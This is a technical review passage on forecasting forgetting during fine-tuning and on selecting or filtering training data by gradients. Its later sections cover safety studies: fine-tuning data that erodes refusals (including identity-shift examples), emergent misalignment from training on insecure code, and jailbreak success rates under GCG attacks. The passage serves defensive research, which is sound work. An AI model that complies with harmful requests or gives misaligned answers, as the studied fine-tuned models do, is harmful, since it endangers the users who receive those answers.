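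The constraint protects only each task's average loss. If the old task's two stored examples have gradients (−3, 1) and (1, 1), the projected step should raise the loss on one and lower it on the other, each by 0.4. Protecting every example requires a separate constraint for each.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested the method on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After five passes through each task in turn, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 43%, and accuracy on earlier tasks had dropped 40 percentage points since the network learned them. With the constraint, the average was 89% and the drop was 2 points. With a single pass through each task, training took about 12 times as long with the constraint as without it.

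*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning (2026)* applies a similar constraint to language models, to stop safety training from eroding general abilities. It removes the part of the update that lies along the gradients of reference tasks such as reasoning and coding, so the predicted change on those tasks is zero, which rules out predicted improvements as well as harm. With g = (3, 1) and an old gradient of (1, 1), Gradient Episodic Memory would leave the step unchanged, because it should help both tasks. Removing the part along the old gradient leaves (1, −1), which cuts the predicted improvement on the new example from 1.0 to 0.2.

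Checking only the first step can miss harm that appears later in the run. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse (2026)* argues that fine-tuning can start at a right angle to the directions that matter for safety and still turn towards them, because of the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. For example, let the fine-tuning loss be 5 − u − uw and the probe's loss 1 + w, with both parameters starting at zero. The two gradients are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so their dot product is zero and the first step leaves the probe's loss unchanged. But that step raises u, which gives the fine-tuning loss a negative slope in w, so later steps raise w. After ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, both w and the probe's loss have risen by 0.47.

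The error in this example comes only from the forecast of the update. Because the probe's loss is linear, multiplying its gradient by the actual update after the run would give the exact change in loss. In real runs, both the forecast and the linear approximation can be wrong.

### Forecasts from changes in logits

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, studied what a language model forgets when it is fine-tuned to correct a single error. They fine-tuned BART0 and FLAN-T5 models with 0.4 to 3 billion parameters on one wrongly answered question at a time, and checked which of 3,600 examples from earlier training the model no longer answered correctly. The models forgot between 1% and 10% of the examples they had previously answered correctly.

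In one case, correcting a question about public relations made FLAN-T5 fail to recognize that two questions about losing weight quickly were duplicates. The logits of the first answer token show what happened:

| Token | Public relations question, before and after | Weight-loss question, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" | −6.05, −9.43 | −2.30, −2.56 |
| "Duplicates" | −6.24, −10.02 | −2.23, −2.63 |

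Neither token was a plausible answer to the public relations question, so the large drops there did no harm. Roughly a tenth of each drop carried over to the weight-loss question, where the correct answer had led by only 0.07 and ended up 0.07 behind.

The empirical neural tangent kernel predicts this transfer. If K₁₁ is the kernel of the corrected example with itself and K₂₁ its kernel with the probe, then to first order

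change in probe's logits = K₂₁ K₁₁⁻¹ × change in corrected example's logits

In the earlier logistic model, the factor was 4/5. The formula uses the measured change on the corrected example, so it needs no learning rate. But computing the full kernel is impractical because it takes a backward pass for every word in the vocabulary at every output token. Jin and Ren instead used dot products of the network's final-layer representations, which give the right kernel if training changes only the output layer.

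They compared this forecast with two others. One predicted that examples forgotten often in the past would be forgotten again. The other, a classifier trained on past cases, combined how often an example had been forgotten with a learned similarity between the two examples. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted forgetting that actually occurred with the share of forgotten examples found (100 is perfect).

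| Model and part trained | Past frequency | Output-layer kernel | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 79.3 |
| BART0, everything | 55.8 | 43.3 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, output layer | 60.0 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 43.9 | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, everything | 48.4 | 12.7 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, output layer | 63.6 | 59.0 | 65.9 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 17.5 | 43.0 |

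The kernel forecast used only the output layer's kernel. It beat the forecast based on past frequency in two of the three cases where training changed only that layer, and lost badly wherever training changed other layers. Those losses show that the output layer's kernel is a poor substitute for the full kernel, but not how well the full kernel would predict.

The trained classifier did best almost everywhere, but on FLAN-T5 with LoRA or full fine-tuning it was only 2 to 5 points better than predicting from how often each example had been forgotten before. Some examples are easy to forget whatever the model learns next. The forecasts still helped choose which old examples to replay (mix back into training). When BART0 was fine-tuned to correct a series of errors, its accuracy on old examples fell by 9.3% without replay, 5.8% with random replay and 1.6% when the classifier chose the examples.

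### Forecasts over a thousand steps

In a second study, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, tested the dot products directly on much longer runs. They fine-tuned all the parameters of OLMo-1B on each of 85 tasks, for 1,000 steps with batches of 8. After each run they measured how much the loss had risen on about 142,000 documents from the pretraining data. They then correlated these rises with four possible predictors:

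| Predictor | Correlation with actual rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.049 |
| Similarity of the model's representations | 0.021 |
| Gradient-update product | −0.003 |
| Gradient-gradient product, with the sign that predicts harm | 0.061 |

The gradient-update product was essentially useless for predicting which documents the run had harmed, even though it used the real weight change from the finished run. The gradient-gradient product had the right sign but accounted for less than half a percent of the variation. Randomness in training is unlikely to explain these poor predictions. When Jin and Ren repeated runs on eight tasks with a different random seed, using the larger OLMo-7B, the patterns of forgetting under the two seeds correlated at 0.94.

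The forgetting had a simple structure that the gradients did not capture. The results can be arranged in a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. Multiplying one number per task by one number per document reproduced more than half of the variation in this table, and adding the products of two more such pairs raised this to at least 69%. A table built from a few such products is called low-rank. A gradient forecast has the same form, a vector for the task times a vector for the document, but it takes both vectors from derivatives at the starting point. Jin and Ren's alternative, matrix completion, learns much shorter vectors from past forgetting.

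Matrix completion forecasts a new task's effects by measuring the forgetting of 30 documents and predicting the rest from earlier tasks. On OLMo-7B-Instruct, where forgetting meant losing a correct answer, the forecasts had an F1 score of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A model that only added a number for the task to a number for the example scored 55.8, so most of the success came from knowing which examples are fragile and which tasks are destructive. On OLMo-1B, the only model on which gradients were tested, completion was barely more accurate than comparing texts by their embeddings on familiar kinds of task (an error of 2.79 against 2.81), but clearly better on unfamiliar ones (2.82 against 3.53 for the version with short learned vectors).

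Jin and Ren did not score the gradient products on the same error measure as completion, but they used both methods to choose documents for replay. Choosing documents by gradient product did no better than choosing them at random, while choosing them by the forgetting that completion predicted reduced the harm significantly in most settings. Completion has an advantage over a true forecast because its 30 measurements come from the new run. The main version needs a complete practice run, while a less accurate version takes the measurements after the first 10% of training.

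The pattern may also be harder to exploit in newer models. Three pairs of numbers explained over 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 65% for OLMo2.

### Harm signals layer by layer

When a dot product is summed over a whole network, contributions of opposite sign from different layers can cancel. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning (2026)* therefore computes a separate dot product of the gradient and the update for each layer, averaged over the layer's weight matrices. The update is the total weight change from fine-tuning on mathematics, and the gradients come from other benchmarks, which cover general reasoning, knowledge and safety.

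In Llama-3.1-8B, the update mostly pointed in a direction that should help on those benchmarks. In two Qwen2.5 models, the signal was weaker and changed sign from layer to layer. Accordingly, the average score on the other benchmarks rose from 41.6 to 43.3 for Llama, but fell from 54.1 to 52.7 for the 7B Qwen model and from 47.3 to 41.1 for the 3B model.

Three models are too few to establish that the signal predicts harm, and computing it requires the finished weights. It also covers whole benchmarks, so errors on individual inputs average out. The paper gives a reason to expect the signal to be less reliable on inputs the model already handles well, which are the ones people want to protect. Their loss gradients are close to zero, so most of the increase in loss comes from curvature, which a first-order approximation leaves out. Predicting the margin instead of the loss, as suggested earlier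 for confident answers, avoids part of this problem.

### An accurate local model that could not forecast forgetting

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) used margins in the most careful attempt so far to predict which individual answers a model will forget. In most of their experiments, a model learned 320 invented facts and then 128 new ones, and they protected 64 of the first 320. In the others, they protected 64 true facts that the model already knew while training it on false statements about other subjects. They trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using LoRA, plain SGD and clipped gradients, usually for 40 steps. They checked the margins every ten steps and counted a fact as forgotten if its margin was below zero at any check.

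Their *response model* replaces the gradient with a finite difference taken through training itself. It works as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuning once, as a reference.
2. Find eight directions in parameter space to which the margins of 16 protected facts are most sensitive.
3. Go back to a chosen step, nudge the parameters by 0.02 along one direction, and replay the rest of the run with the same batches. Repeat with a nudge of −0.02.
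4. Divide the difference between the two resulting margins by 0.04. This gives a response coefficient, the change in a later margin per unit of nudge.

The coefficients account for how later steps amplify or shrink a nudge, which a single gradient leaves out. To test them, Su and Zhang nudged the parameters along new combinations of the eight directions. At a learning rate of 0.002, the predicted and measured changes in margin correlated at 0.974 to 0.998 over 15 runs on six models. With random directions the correlation was 0.057, because the changes were smaller than the rounding noise. Doubling a nudge roughly doubled its effect throughout the run under SGD, but only for about the first ten steps under Adam.

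They then made five predictions about forgetting, set the criteria for success in advance, and tested each on new data. All five failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The probability that each fact would be forgotten | Mean error of 0.060, above the limit of 0.05; every error was a false alarm |
| Changing the direction of added noise would change the forgetting rate by 0.145 | It changed by 0.032 |
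| The drift of the coefficients would show which facts have the largest prediction errors | Rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 on new facts |
| Two runs with the same margins would have the same prospects | They did not |
| A two-dimensional summary of the gradients would show how runs diverge | It predicted how far they diverged but not in which direction |

The first prediction narrowly missed its target, but the third failed completely. Su and Zhang attribute this to how far fine-tuning moves the parameters. In Qwen3-0.6B they had tested nudges up to a length of 0.08, where the relative error was already 37%. The typical margin was 0.71 and the typical response 0.50 per unit, so forgetting a fact takes a movement of about 0.71 / 0.50 = 1.4, about 18 times the largest they had tested. Random variation between batches alone moves the parameters by about 0.77 over 40 steps, so every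 run leaves the tested region. They also prove that no amount of local measurement can fix this, because two training processes can match exactly inside the tested region and have completely different chances of forgetting outside it.

### Bounding the probability instead

Su and Zhang therefore settled for an upper limit on the probability that a fact left intact by one run would be destroyed by another run from the same starting point with its batches in a different order. Such a limit can be useful even when an exact forecast is impossible.

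Let *a* be the lowest margin the fact reaches in the reference run, minus a safety allowance of 0.01. To lose the fact, random differences between batches must push its margin down by more than *a*. Clipping limits each push to some maximum c, and pushes in different directions partly cancel. Freedman's inequality, a standard result about sums of random steps, then gives

probability of forgetting ≤ exp( −(a − R)² / (2[V + c(a − R)/3]) )

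where V is the estimated variance of the total push, doubled for safety. The inequality needs a fixed set of response coefficients, but the real ones change during the run. R is the largest error this change could cause. It adds up the differences between the coefficients for each point in the run and those for its end, multiplied by the largest possible effect of a clipped step. The bound applies only if R is smaller than *a*.

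For a fact with a = 0.7, V = 0.02 and c = 0.03, the bound depends on R as follows:

| R | Upper limit on the probability of forgetting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.7 or more | No bound |

Su and Zhang certify a fact as safe if its limit is below 5%. They compared the full bound with a simplified version that sets R to zero, using up to 32 new runs in each of 112 conditions (combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed).

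| | Simplified bound | Complete bound |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible facts certified | 81.0% | 23.8% |
| Conditions in which the bound failed | 14 | 0 |
| Times a certified fact was forgotten | 344 in 118,928 | 0 in 34,256 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, all of which had R at least as large as *a*. Their margins varied between runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount, so the first-order model was inaccurate for these facts. Recomputing the bound with the correct coefficients for each point in the run did not prevent such failures. Comparing R with *a* therefore tests whether the first-order model can be trusted at all for a given fact. R was below *a* for 31% of eligible facts, and none of these was forgotten in 44,976 chances.

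However, the complete bound rejects many safe facts. Most facts with R above *a* were retained in every run, though the risk of forgetting rose with the ratio of R to *a*. Among those with R at least 16 times *a*, 63% were forgotten at least once.

The findings call for caution, partly because Su and Zhang noticed the pattern after seeing some of the results. When they then tested it on 43 new conditions, the complete bound always held and the simplified bound failed on only three facts, too few to show much about where failures occur. The test within each condition is also weak, because a fact with a limit of 5% had to be forgotten in at least 8 of 32 runs to count as a failure. The pooled counts are stronger evidence. The mathematical guarantee covers only the linear model, and the experiments do not cover Adam, full fine-tuning or runs longer than 80 steps.

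"Eligible" facts exclude every fact that the reference run itself destroyed, so the method can't warn of those before someone has run the fine-tuning once. Measuring the coefficients took as much computation as 38 runs of 40 steps, or 68 runs of 80 steps. If a fact survives 59 repetitions of the fine-tuning, that also shows, with 95% confidence, that its risk is below 5%. At 80 steps, repetition therefore takes less computation than the method, and it doesn't assume linearity.

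### Why the correlations differ so much

A correlation of −0.003 in one study and 0.998 in another may look like a contradiction, but the two numbers answer different questions.

| | Jin and Ren, OLMo-1B | Su and Zhang, response model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 1,000 steps | 40 steps |
| Parameters trained | All | LoRA adapters |
| Local measurement | One gradient at the start | Small nudges followed through the run |
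| Compression | Random projection | Eight directions chosen from gradients |
| Quantity predicted | Rise in a document's loss caused by the run | Change in a fact's margin caused by an extra nudge |
| Correlation | −0.003 | 0.974 to 0.998 |

The most important difference is probably in what the studies predict. Su and Zhang got their high correlations for small parameter updates in favourable directions. Like Jin and Ren, they failed when they tried to predict the forgetting caused by a fine-tuning run.

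Prediction accuracy also depends on the length of the run and how recently the gradient was computed. Ruscio and colleagues recomputed the gradient before every update and predicted most large one-step increases in old-task loss, whereas Jin and Ren used one gradient for 1,000 steps. In runs that stay in the kernel regime, gradients computed at the start of the run can still predict the logits well.

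The choice of optimizer can explain only part of the failure on OLMo-1B. Adam-style rescaling could have made the gradient-gradient product a poor predictor, but it can't explain why the gradient-update product did even worse. Noise from random projection may also have contributed. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Recomputing the gradients at 10 or 100 checkpoints of the OLMo-1B runs, with and without projection, would help a lot in separating their effects.

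### Protecting a list of known answers

Someone who has to keep a few hundred answers intact through fine-tuning should rely mainly on measurement, and use gradients to change the steps that threaten them. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Before training, record the margin of every answer, using several phrasings of each question. Keep some phrasings out of all later training, to check that the answer itself survives and not just one wording of it.
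2. Do a practice run with the planned data, optimizer and learning rate, and measure the margins at regular intervals. The lowest margin in this run is a good guide to risk. In five of six conditions where Su and Zhang compared the two, it ranked facts better than their simplified bound did.
3. Add the answers that were lost or came close to it to the training mix, together with a sample of general pretraining data. *Forgetting in Language Models (2026)* finds that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. Penalizing the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on that data works better than training on it with the usual loss. If too many answers are still at risk, try a lower learning rate. Jin and Ren found much more forgetting on all examples at 0.000005 than at 0.000002.
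4. If particular answers remain fragile, constrain the steps. Take the dot product of each answer's current margin gradient with the whole proposed update, including Adam's stored history and weight decay, and alter the update if it would lower a margin that has little room left. Use separate constraints for the most important answers, because an average can hide a loss.
5. Measure the real margins throughout the final run and save checkpoints often, so that training can return to the last one at which every answer was intact. A constraint that holds to first order at every step can still let small losses build up.
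6. If others will repeat the fine-tuning with different batch orders, repeat it several times before promising that an answer is safe. With the same settings, Su and Zhang saw anywhere from 0 to 233 cases of forgetting depending on the random seed. Start again from step 1 if the starting model changes.

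## Screening and selecting training data by predicted effect

The previous section started from a planned fine-tuning run and forecast which inputs it would harm. Data selection starts from the inputs and uses the predicted effect on them to decide which examples go into the run. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose probe inputs that express a wanted behaviour, such as correctly solved mathematics problems, or an unwanted one, such as harmful requests with compliant answers.
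2. Predict how a step on each candidate example would change the loss on the probes.
3. Keep the candidates that most lower the loss on wanted answers, or drop those that most lower it on unwanted ones.
4. Train on the result, measure the behaviour, and compare it with training on a random selection of the same size.

Selecting training data only requires ranking the candidates, so a score can be useful even if it gets the size of every change in loss wrong. But the score predicts the effect of one or a few steps, while the loss is measured after hundreds or thousands. A score that is accurate for one step can therefore select poor training data.

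### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, developed a version of this procedure that later work often uses as a baseline. They wanted to find the instruction data (requests paired with good answers) that would best teach a particular skill, given only a handful of examples of it. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
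2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's gradient and convert it to the direction of the step Adam would take, using the averages m and v from this warm-up run.
3. Shorten each direction to 8,192 numbers by random projection and store it. The store can be reused for other skills.
4. Average the plain gradients of the target examples at each checkpoint, and project the average in the same way.
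5. Take the cosine between each candidate's direction and the target gradient, multiply it by the learning rate, and add up the results over the checkpoints.
6. If the target has several subtasks, give each candidate its highest score on any of them. Train on the top 5%.

The method uses a warm-up because the later checkpoints and Adam's averages depend on the training data, which it has not yet chosen. Skipping the warm-up gave worse results.

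Xia and colleagues chose the cosine because the dot product strongly favours short answers when the loss is a mean over tokens, since longer answers then tend to have shorter gradients. Selecting by dot product produced markedly worse models. Under Adam, however, the optimizer's stored history can change a ranking by cosine, because it changes the length of each candidate's direction, while a ranking by dot product is unaffected.

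Training on the selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples often gave better results than training on the whole pool. Examples selected with a small model also worked for larger models and other model families.

### Lower loss without better answers

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) separates how such methods measure the similarity between a candidate and the probes from how they use those similarities to pick a set of examples. It compares LESS's gradients with two measures that take less compute, one based on the model's hidden states and one on a standard text-embedding model.

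For each measure, they sorted the candidates into ten groups from most to least similar and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. With LESS, the loss on the probes rose steadily from the most similar group to the least similar. The other measures showed little or no such pattern, and in some cases the least similar group gave the lowest loss. Gradient scores therefore predicted loss after a complete fine-tuning run, whereas Jin and Ren found near-zero correlations for forgetting. Averaging over 500 training examples and a set of probes probably helped, because errors on individual pairs partly cancel.

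Lower loss did not reliably lead to better answers. On four of five benchmarks, training on the group most similar by text embedding produced a better model than training on the group most similar by LESS, despite a much higher loss on the probes. One likely reason is that the loss depends on every token of a reference answer, and so partly on its style, while a benchmark may score only the final result.

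Nayak and colleagues also varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000. LESS gave the lowest probe loss at every size and the best benchmark scores on three of the five tasks. Random selection was usually worse at small sizes but often caught up at larger ones. With a newer pool of candidates, Dolci Instruct, the measures that needed less compute matched or beat LESS on the benchmarks, even though LESS still predicted the loss well. In some settings, no selection method improved on the model without fine-tuning.

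Gradient selection needs a forward and a backward pass over the whole pool, so it has to beat simpler methods by enough to justify the extra computation. Nayak and colleagues found that a model with 135 million parameters could score data for larger models. *LESSER* (2026) instead uses only the output layer's gradients. Across four models it often beat random selection, but hidden-state similarity was competitive on several benchmarks. When some problems were deliberately corrupted, they made up 29.7% of the data *LESSER* selected, compared with 27.3% for full gradients and far more for random selection. In reinforcement learning, where *LESSER* chose new data after every ten updates, it matched the final accuracy of random selection with 70% fewer steps.

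Output-layer gradients predicted forgetting poorly when Jin and Ren tested them on fully fine-tuned models. Selecting training data requires less accuracy, because choosing one useful example over another does little harm.

### Choosing a set of examples

Ranking candidates one at a time ignores how they interact. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero, and two probes with losses ½(1 − a)² and ½(1 − b)², so the average loss starts at 0.5. Training on example X would raise a by 0.5, and training on example Y would raise b by 0.4. The pool also contains a copy of X, and one step will use two examples and add their effects.

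| Examples in the step | Sum of predicted falls in average loss | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| X and its copy | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| X and Y | 0.45 | 0.35 |

X and its copy have the highest individual scores but make the worse pair. The first-order formula predicts the same loss reduction for both, although the second reduces the loss less once the model has trained on the first.

Nayak and colleagues saw something similar with LESS's rule, which ranks candidates by their highest similarity to any probe. It consistently did worse than other rules on three of the five tasks, possibly because it picked examples that resembled only some of the probes. For small selections, a better rule was to cycle through the probes, taking the most similar remaining candidate for each.

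*TAROT* (Feng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor selections for varied targets to adding up individual scores and to a few dominant gradient directions that outweigh all the others. Its method first rescales the projected gradients so that every direction varies equally (whitening). It then chooses examples that minimize the optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn the selected set into the target set. In a test with photographs of street scenes, an additive method chose images clustered around the centre of the target set, while *TAROT*'s selection covered more of the set's variety. After whitening, the distances no longer correspond to a predicted change in loss, so they are useful only for choosing data.

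### How the optimizer changes the choice

OptiSelect, which chooses data at every pretraining step, handles duplicates by subtracting a penalty from their scores. In the example above, once X is in the batch, the penalty lowers the copy's score from 0.25 to 0 and leaves Y's at 0.20, so OptiSelect picks Y.

Fan and colleagues used this method to study how the optimizer affects selection. In their theory, the expected gain from selection depends on the spread of the scores. If every candidate has nearly the same score, picking the best ones is hardly better than picking at random. If the scores follow a bell curve and the method keeps the top half, the expected gain is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is how far above average the selected examples score.

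The optimizer changes the spread of predicted effects because it changes the step each candidate would cause. AdamW enlarges the movement of parameters that usually have small gradients, so candidates that affect those parameters stand out. Lion moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the new gradient only to help decide the direction. Its stored momentum usually outweighs the gradient from one new example, so most candidates would cause almost the same step.

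Fan and colleagues trained models with 124 and 720 million parameters on web text, with five benchmarks as the target. At each step they drew twice as many candidates as they needed. The table gives the reduction in loss on held-out examples from the benchmarks, compared with ordinary training for the same number of steps. AdEMAMix adds a slower momentum to Adam, Sophia rescales steps by estimated curvature, and D-Muon is a version of Muon.

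| Optimizer | 124 million parameters | 720 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| D-Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

The small gains for Lion fit the theory. The theory also predicts a wider spread of scores for AdamW and Sophia than for plain gradients, but it does not predict whether AdamW or Sophia should gain more. Each result comes from a single run, so the smallest differences may be noise.

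When D-Muon was the training optimizer, scoring candidates with AdamW's scaling, or even with plain gradients, worked better than scoring them with an approximation of D-Muon's own step. This is surprising, since the score is supposed to predict the effect of the next step. The approximation may be poor, or the batch that helps most on the next step may not be the best one for the rest of the run. Methods such as AdamW-influence predict effects a few steps further ahead, but require more computation.

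OptiSelect's gains also disappear when the comparison counts every token it processes. It runs a forward and a backward pass on twice as many tokens as it trains on, and ordinary training on that larger number of tokens gave better results with all five optimizers.

### Filtering with one safety probe

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing openly harmful, and text-based filters may miss such examples. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores each example by its predicted effect on a simple measure of safety. The measure is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" as the first word of the model's response to one harmful request, since refusals often begin with "I". An example gets a high score if a training step on it would lower this difference.

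GradShield first fine-tunes on all the data and tests the resulting model, so a harmless data set needs no filtering. If the model fails the test, GradShield scores each example, fits one or two bell curves to the scores, and removes the examples above a cut-off. It then trains and tests again, adjusting the cut-off if necessary. Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of fine-tuning.

The main tests fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The harmful examples were direct answers to dangerous questions, toxic "red-team" conversations, or identity-shift examples, which make a model less safe without looking harmful. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answered.

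| Defence | Direct answers | Red-team conversations | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| SafeInstr, which adds safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

GradShield is the only defence in the table that works well in all three columns, although SafeInstr does better on the red-team conversations. In a test with more contamination, where half the examples were harmful, the model answered 26% of harmful requests after GradShield's first cut and 1% after a second. When 90% of the examples were harmful, it still answered 25% after two cuts.

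The task may be easier than screening a real data set, because dialogue summaries look nothing like answers to dangerous questions. Hu and colleagues also assume that the safety test catches all harm, and they exclude hidden triggers and coded messages. They prove that a version of the score with gradients averaged over training approximates the effect of leaving an example out, but the relative error can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The practical score uses only gradients from the start of training. Its success here shows that a rough ranking can separate two very different groups of examples without accurate predictions for each one.

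### Ranking ordinary examples by risk

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* ranks examples within ordinary instruction data, which is a harder task. It first gets two reference directions in parameter space, a "danger" direction from fine-tuning on harmful answers and a "safety" direction from preference training on safe answers. An example's score is the cosine between its one-step update and the danger direction, minus the cosine between that update and the safety direction, summed over the weight matrices.

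To test the scores, the researchers divided each data set by risk into five groups of 1,000 examples and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests after training on each group from Dolly, a set of human-written instructions. The reward model is a baseline that scores each example's safety from its text.

| Method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
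|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Risk score without normalization | 13% | 32% | 41% | 17% | 1% |
| Reward model | 60% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 5% |

Without normalization, examples with short responses got high scores whether or not they damaged safety, and the ranking mostly failed. Xia and colleagues had found the same bias when selecting useful data.

When examples were grouped by risk score, harmful compliance fell steadily from the first group to the last in 10 of 12 cases, which covered three models, two data sets and two versions of the danger direction. Grouping by the reward model produced a steady fall in one of six cases. But the average gap between the highest and lowest groups was 44 points for the reward model and 50 for the risk score, so most of the difference between the extremes could be found from the text of the examples. Gradients helped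 mainly to order the examples in between.

Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the data correctly for Llama-3.1-8B, where compliance fell from 80% to 28% across the groups. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* computes the scores at parameter values where safety is especially sensitive to small changes. At less sensitive values, the gap on Dolly shrank from 69 points to 37. Anyone using the method would first have to find suitable values for their own model.

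### Tracing harm back to insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a hard test for a gradient score because the training data and the harmful answers have so little in common.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, took a Qwen model and a Mistral model that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. They collected harmful answers from each model, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by comparing their gradients with those of the answers. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, with 0.5 being chance.

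| Model that computes the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

Mistral's high score of 0.865 comes from a model that had already learned the harmful behaviour. The original models scored close to chance or slightly below it, so screening with this method would not have caught the insecure code before training. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, which could by itself make the two sets of gradients differ. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned on secure code would help to rule this out. With Mistral's answers as the target, Qwen's scores mostly ranked secure code above insecure code, so a filter based on them would have removed the wrong examples.

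#### Filtering a million examples

Reddy and colleagues had more success with general safety. They screened the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used instruction dataset, for similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers. To save time, they used gradients from only the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and compressed them heavily. The screening took an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe answers and released the rest as SafeTulu.

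They then fine-tuned four other models, three times each, and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, with standard errors.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 ± 0.7 | 38.0 ± 1.5 | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 11.7 ± 0.3 |
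| Random 20% removed | 52.0 ± 2.1 | 40.0 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.0 | 9.7 ± 0.7 |
| 20% removed by a language model judge | 47.3 ± 1.2 | 39.0 ± 1.6 | 46.3 ± 2.3 | 8.7 ± 0.7 |
| 20% removed by an earlier gradient filter | 46.3 ± 2.6 | 35.3 ± 2.0 | 49.0 ± 1.2 | 9.3 ± 0.7 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 ± 1.5 | 30.3 ± 0.3 | 41.3 ± 2.4 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |

SafeTulu was best for every model, and performance on other tasks was mostly close to that from training on all the data. Its advantage over random removal is good evidence that the scores reflect something relevant to safety, though for the 8B model, random removal alone accounted for two of the 4.7 points. Under a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, SafeTulu beat the full data by 3 to 7 points.

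It is less clear what the filter detected. It removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets that deal with harmful requests, and some of the removed examples were plain refusals. A refusal and a compliant answer to the same request share a topic and many words, so their gradients may be similar, as the gradients of a fact and its negation are. The earlier gradient filter tries to correct for this by subtracting the similarity to safe answers, but it did worse.

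Removing more data did not always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell from 38% with no removal to 30% with 20% removed, then rose to 39% with 40% removed. Reddy and colleagues also checked whether the filter was just choosing short examples. The removed examples were clearly shorter in six of the 11 main subsets, so length may explain some of the filter's choices but not all.

### Emergent misalignment at the first step

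In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for signs of emergent misalignment in the first training step of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on two versions of the insecure code data. One version presents the code as ordinary help, and the other as material for a security course. In the original work by Betley and colleagues, the educational version caused far less misalignment. Because the code is identical, any difference between the two gradients must come from the framing.

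The probes were questions unrelated to code, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer of similar length. Nadaf predicted changes in the margin, which here is the log probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. As shown earlier, Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Nadaf took the dot product of this step and the gradient of each question's margin. A positive result means the first step should make the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

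The reading was higher for insecure code than for the educational version on 69% of 75 groups of questions, and the average difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference was only about 7% of what the two versions had in common, and their readings correlated at 0.99 across questions. A randomly drawn reading for insecure code would be higher than one for the educational version only about 54% of the time.

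#### What the other texts showed

Comparing insecure code with other kinds of text changes the picture. The table gives the cosine between the first step and the margin's gradient.

| Source of the first step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with prompts and answers scrambled | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary, harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

Harmless chat has a higher cosine than insecure code, and text with the link between question and answer destroyed has the highest. A filter that ranked these data sets by cosine would discard harmless chat before insecure code. Using the random direction as the only control would make the effect of insecure code look enormous, because its cosine is more than 6,000 times as large. Nadaf did not establish why every real text pushed the margin in the same direction.

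The total updates of three published misaligned models had cosines five to seven times smaller than that of the first training step on insecure code. A long training run also moves the parameters in many other directions, so its cosine can be low even if the model's behaviour has changed a lot.

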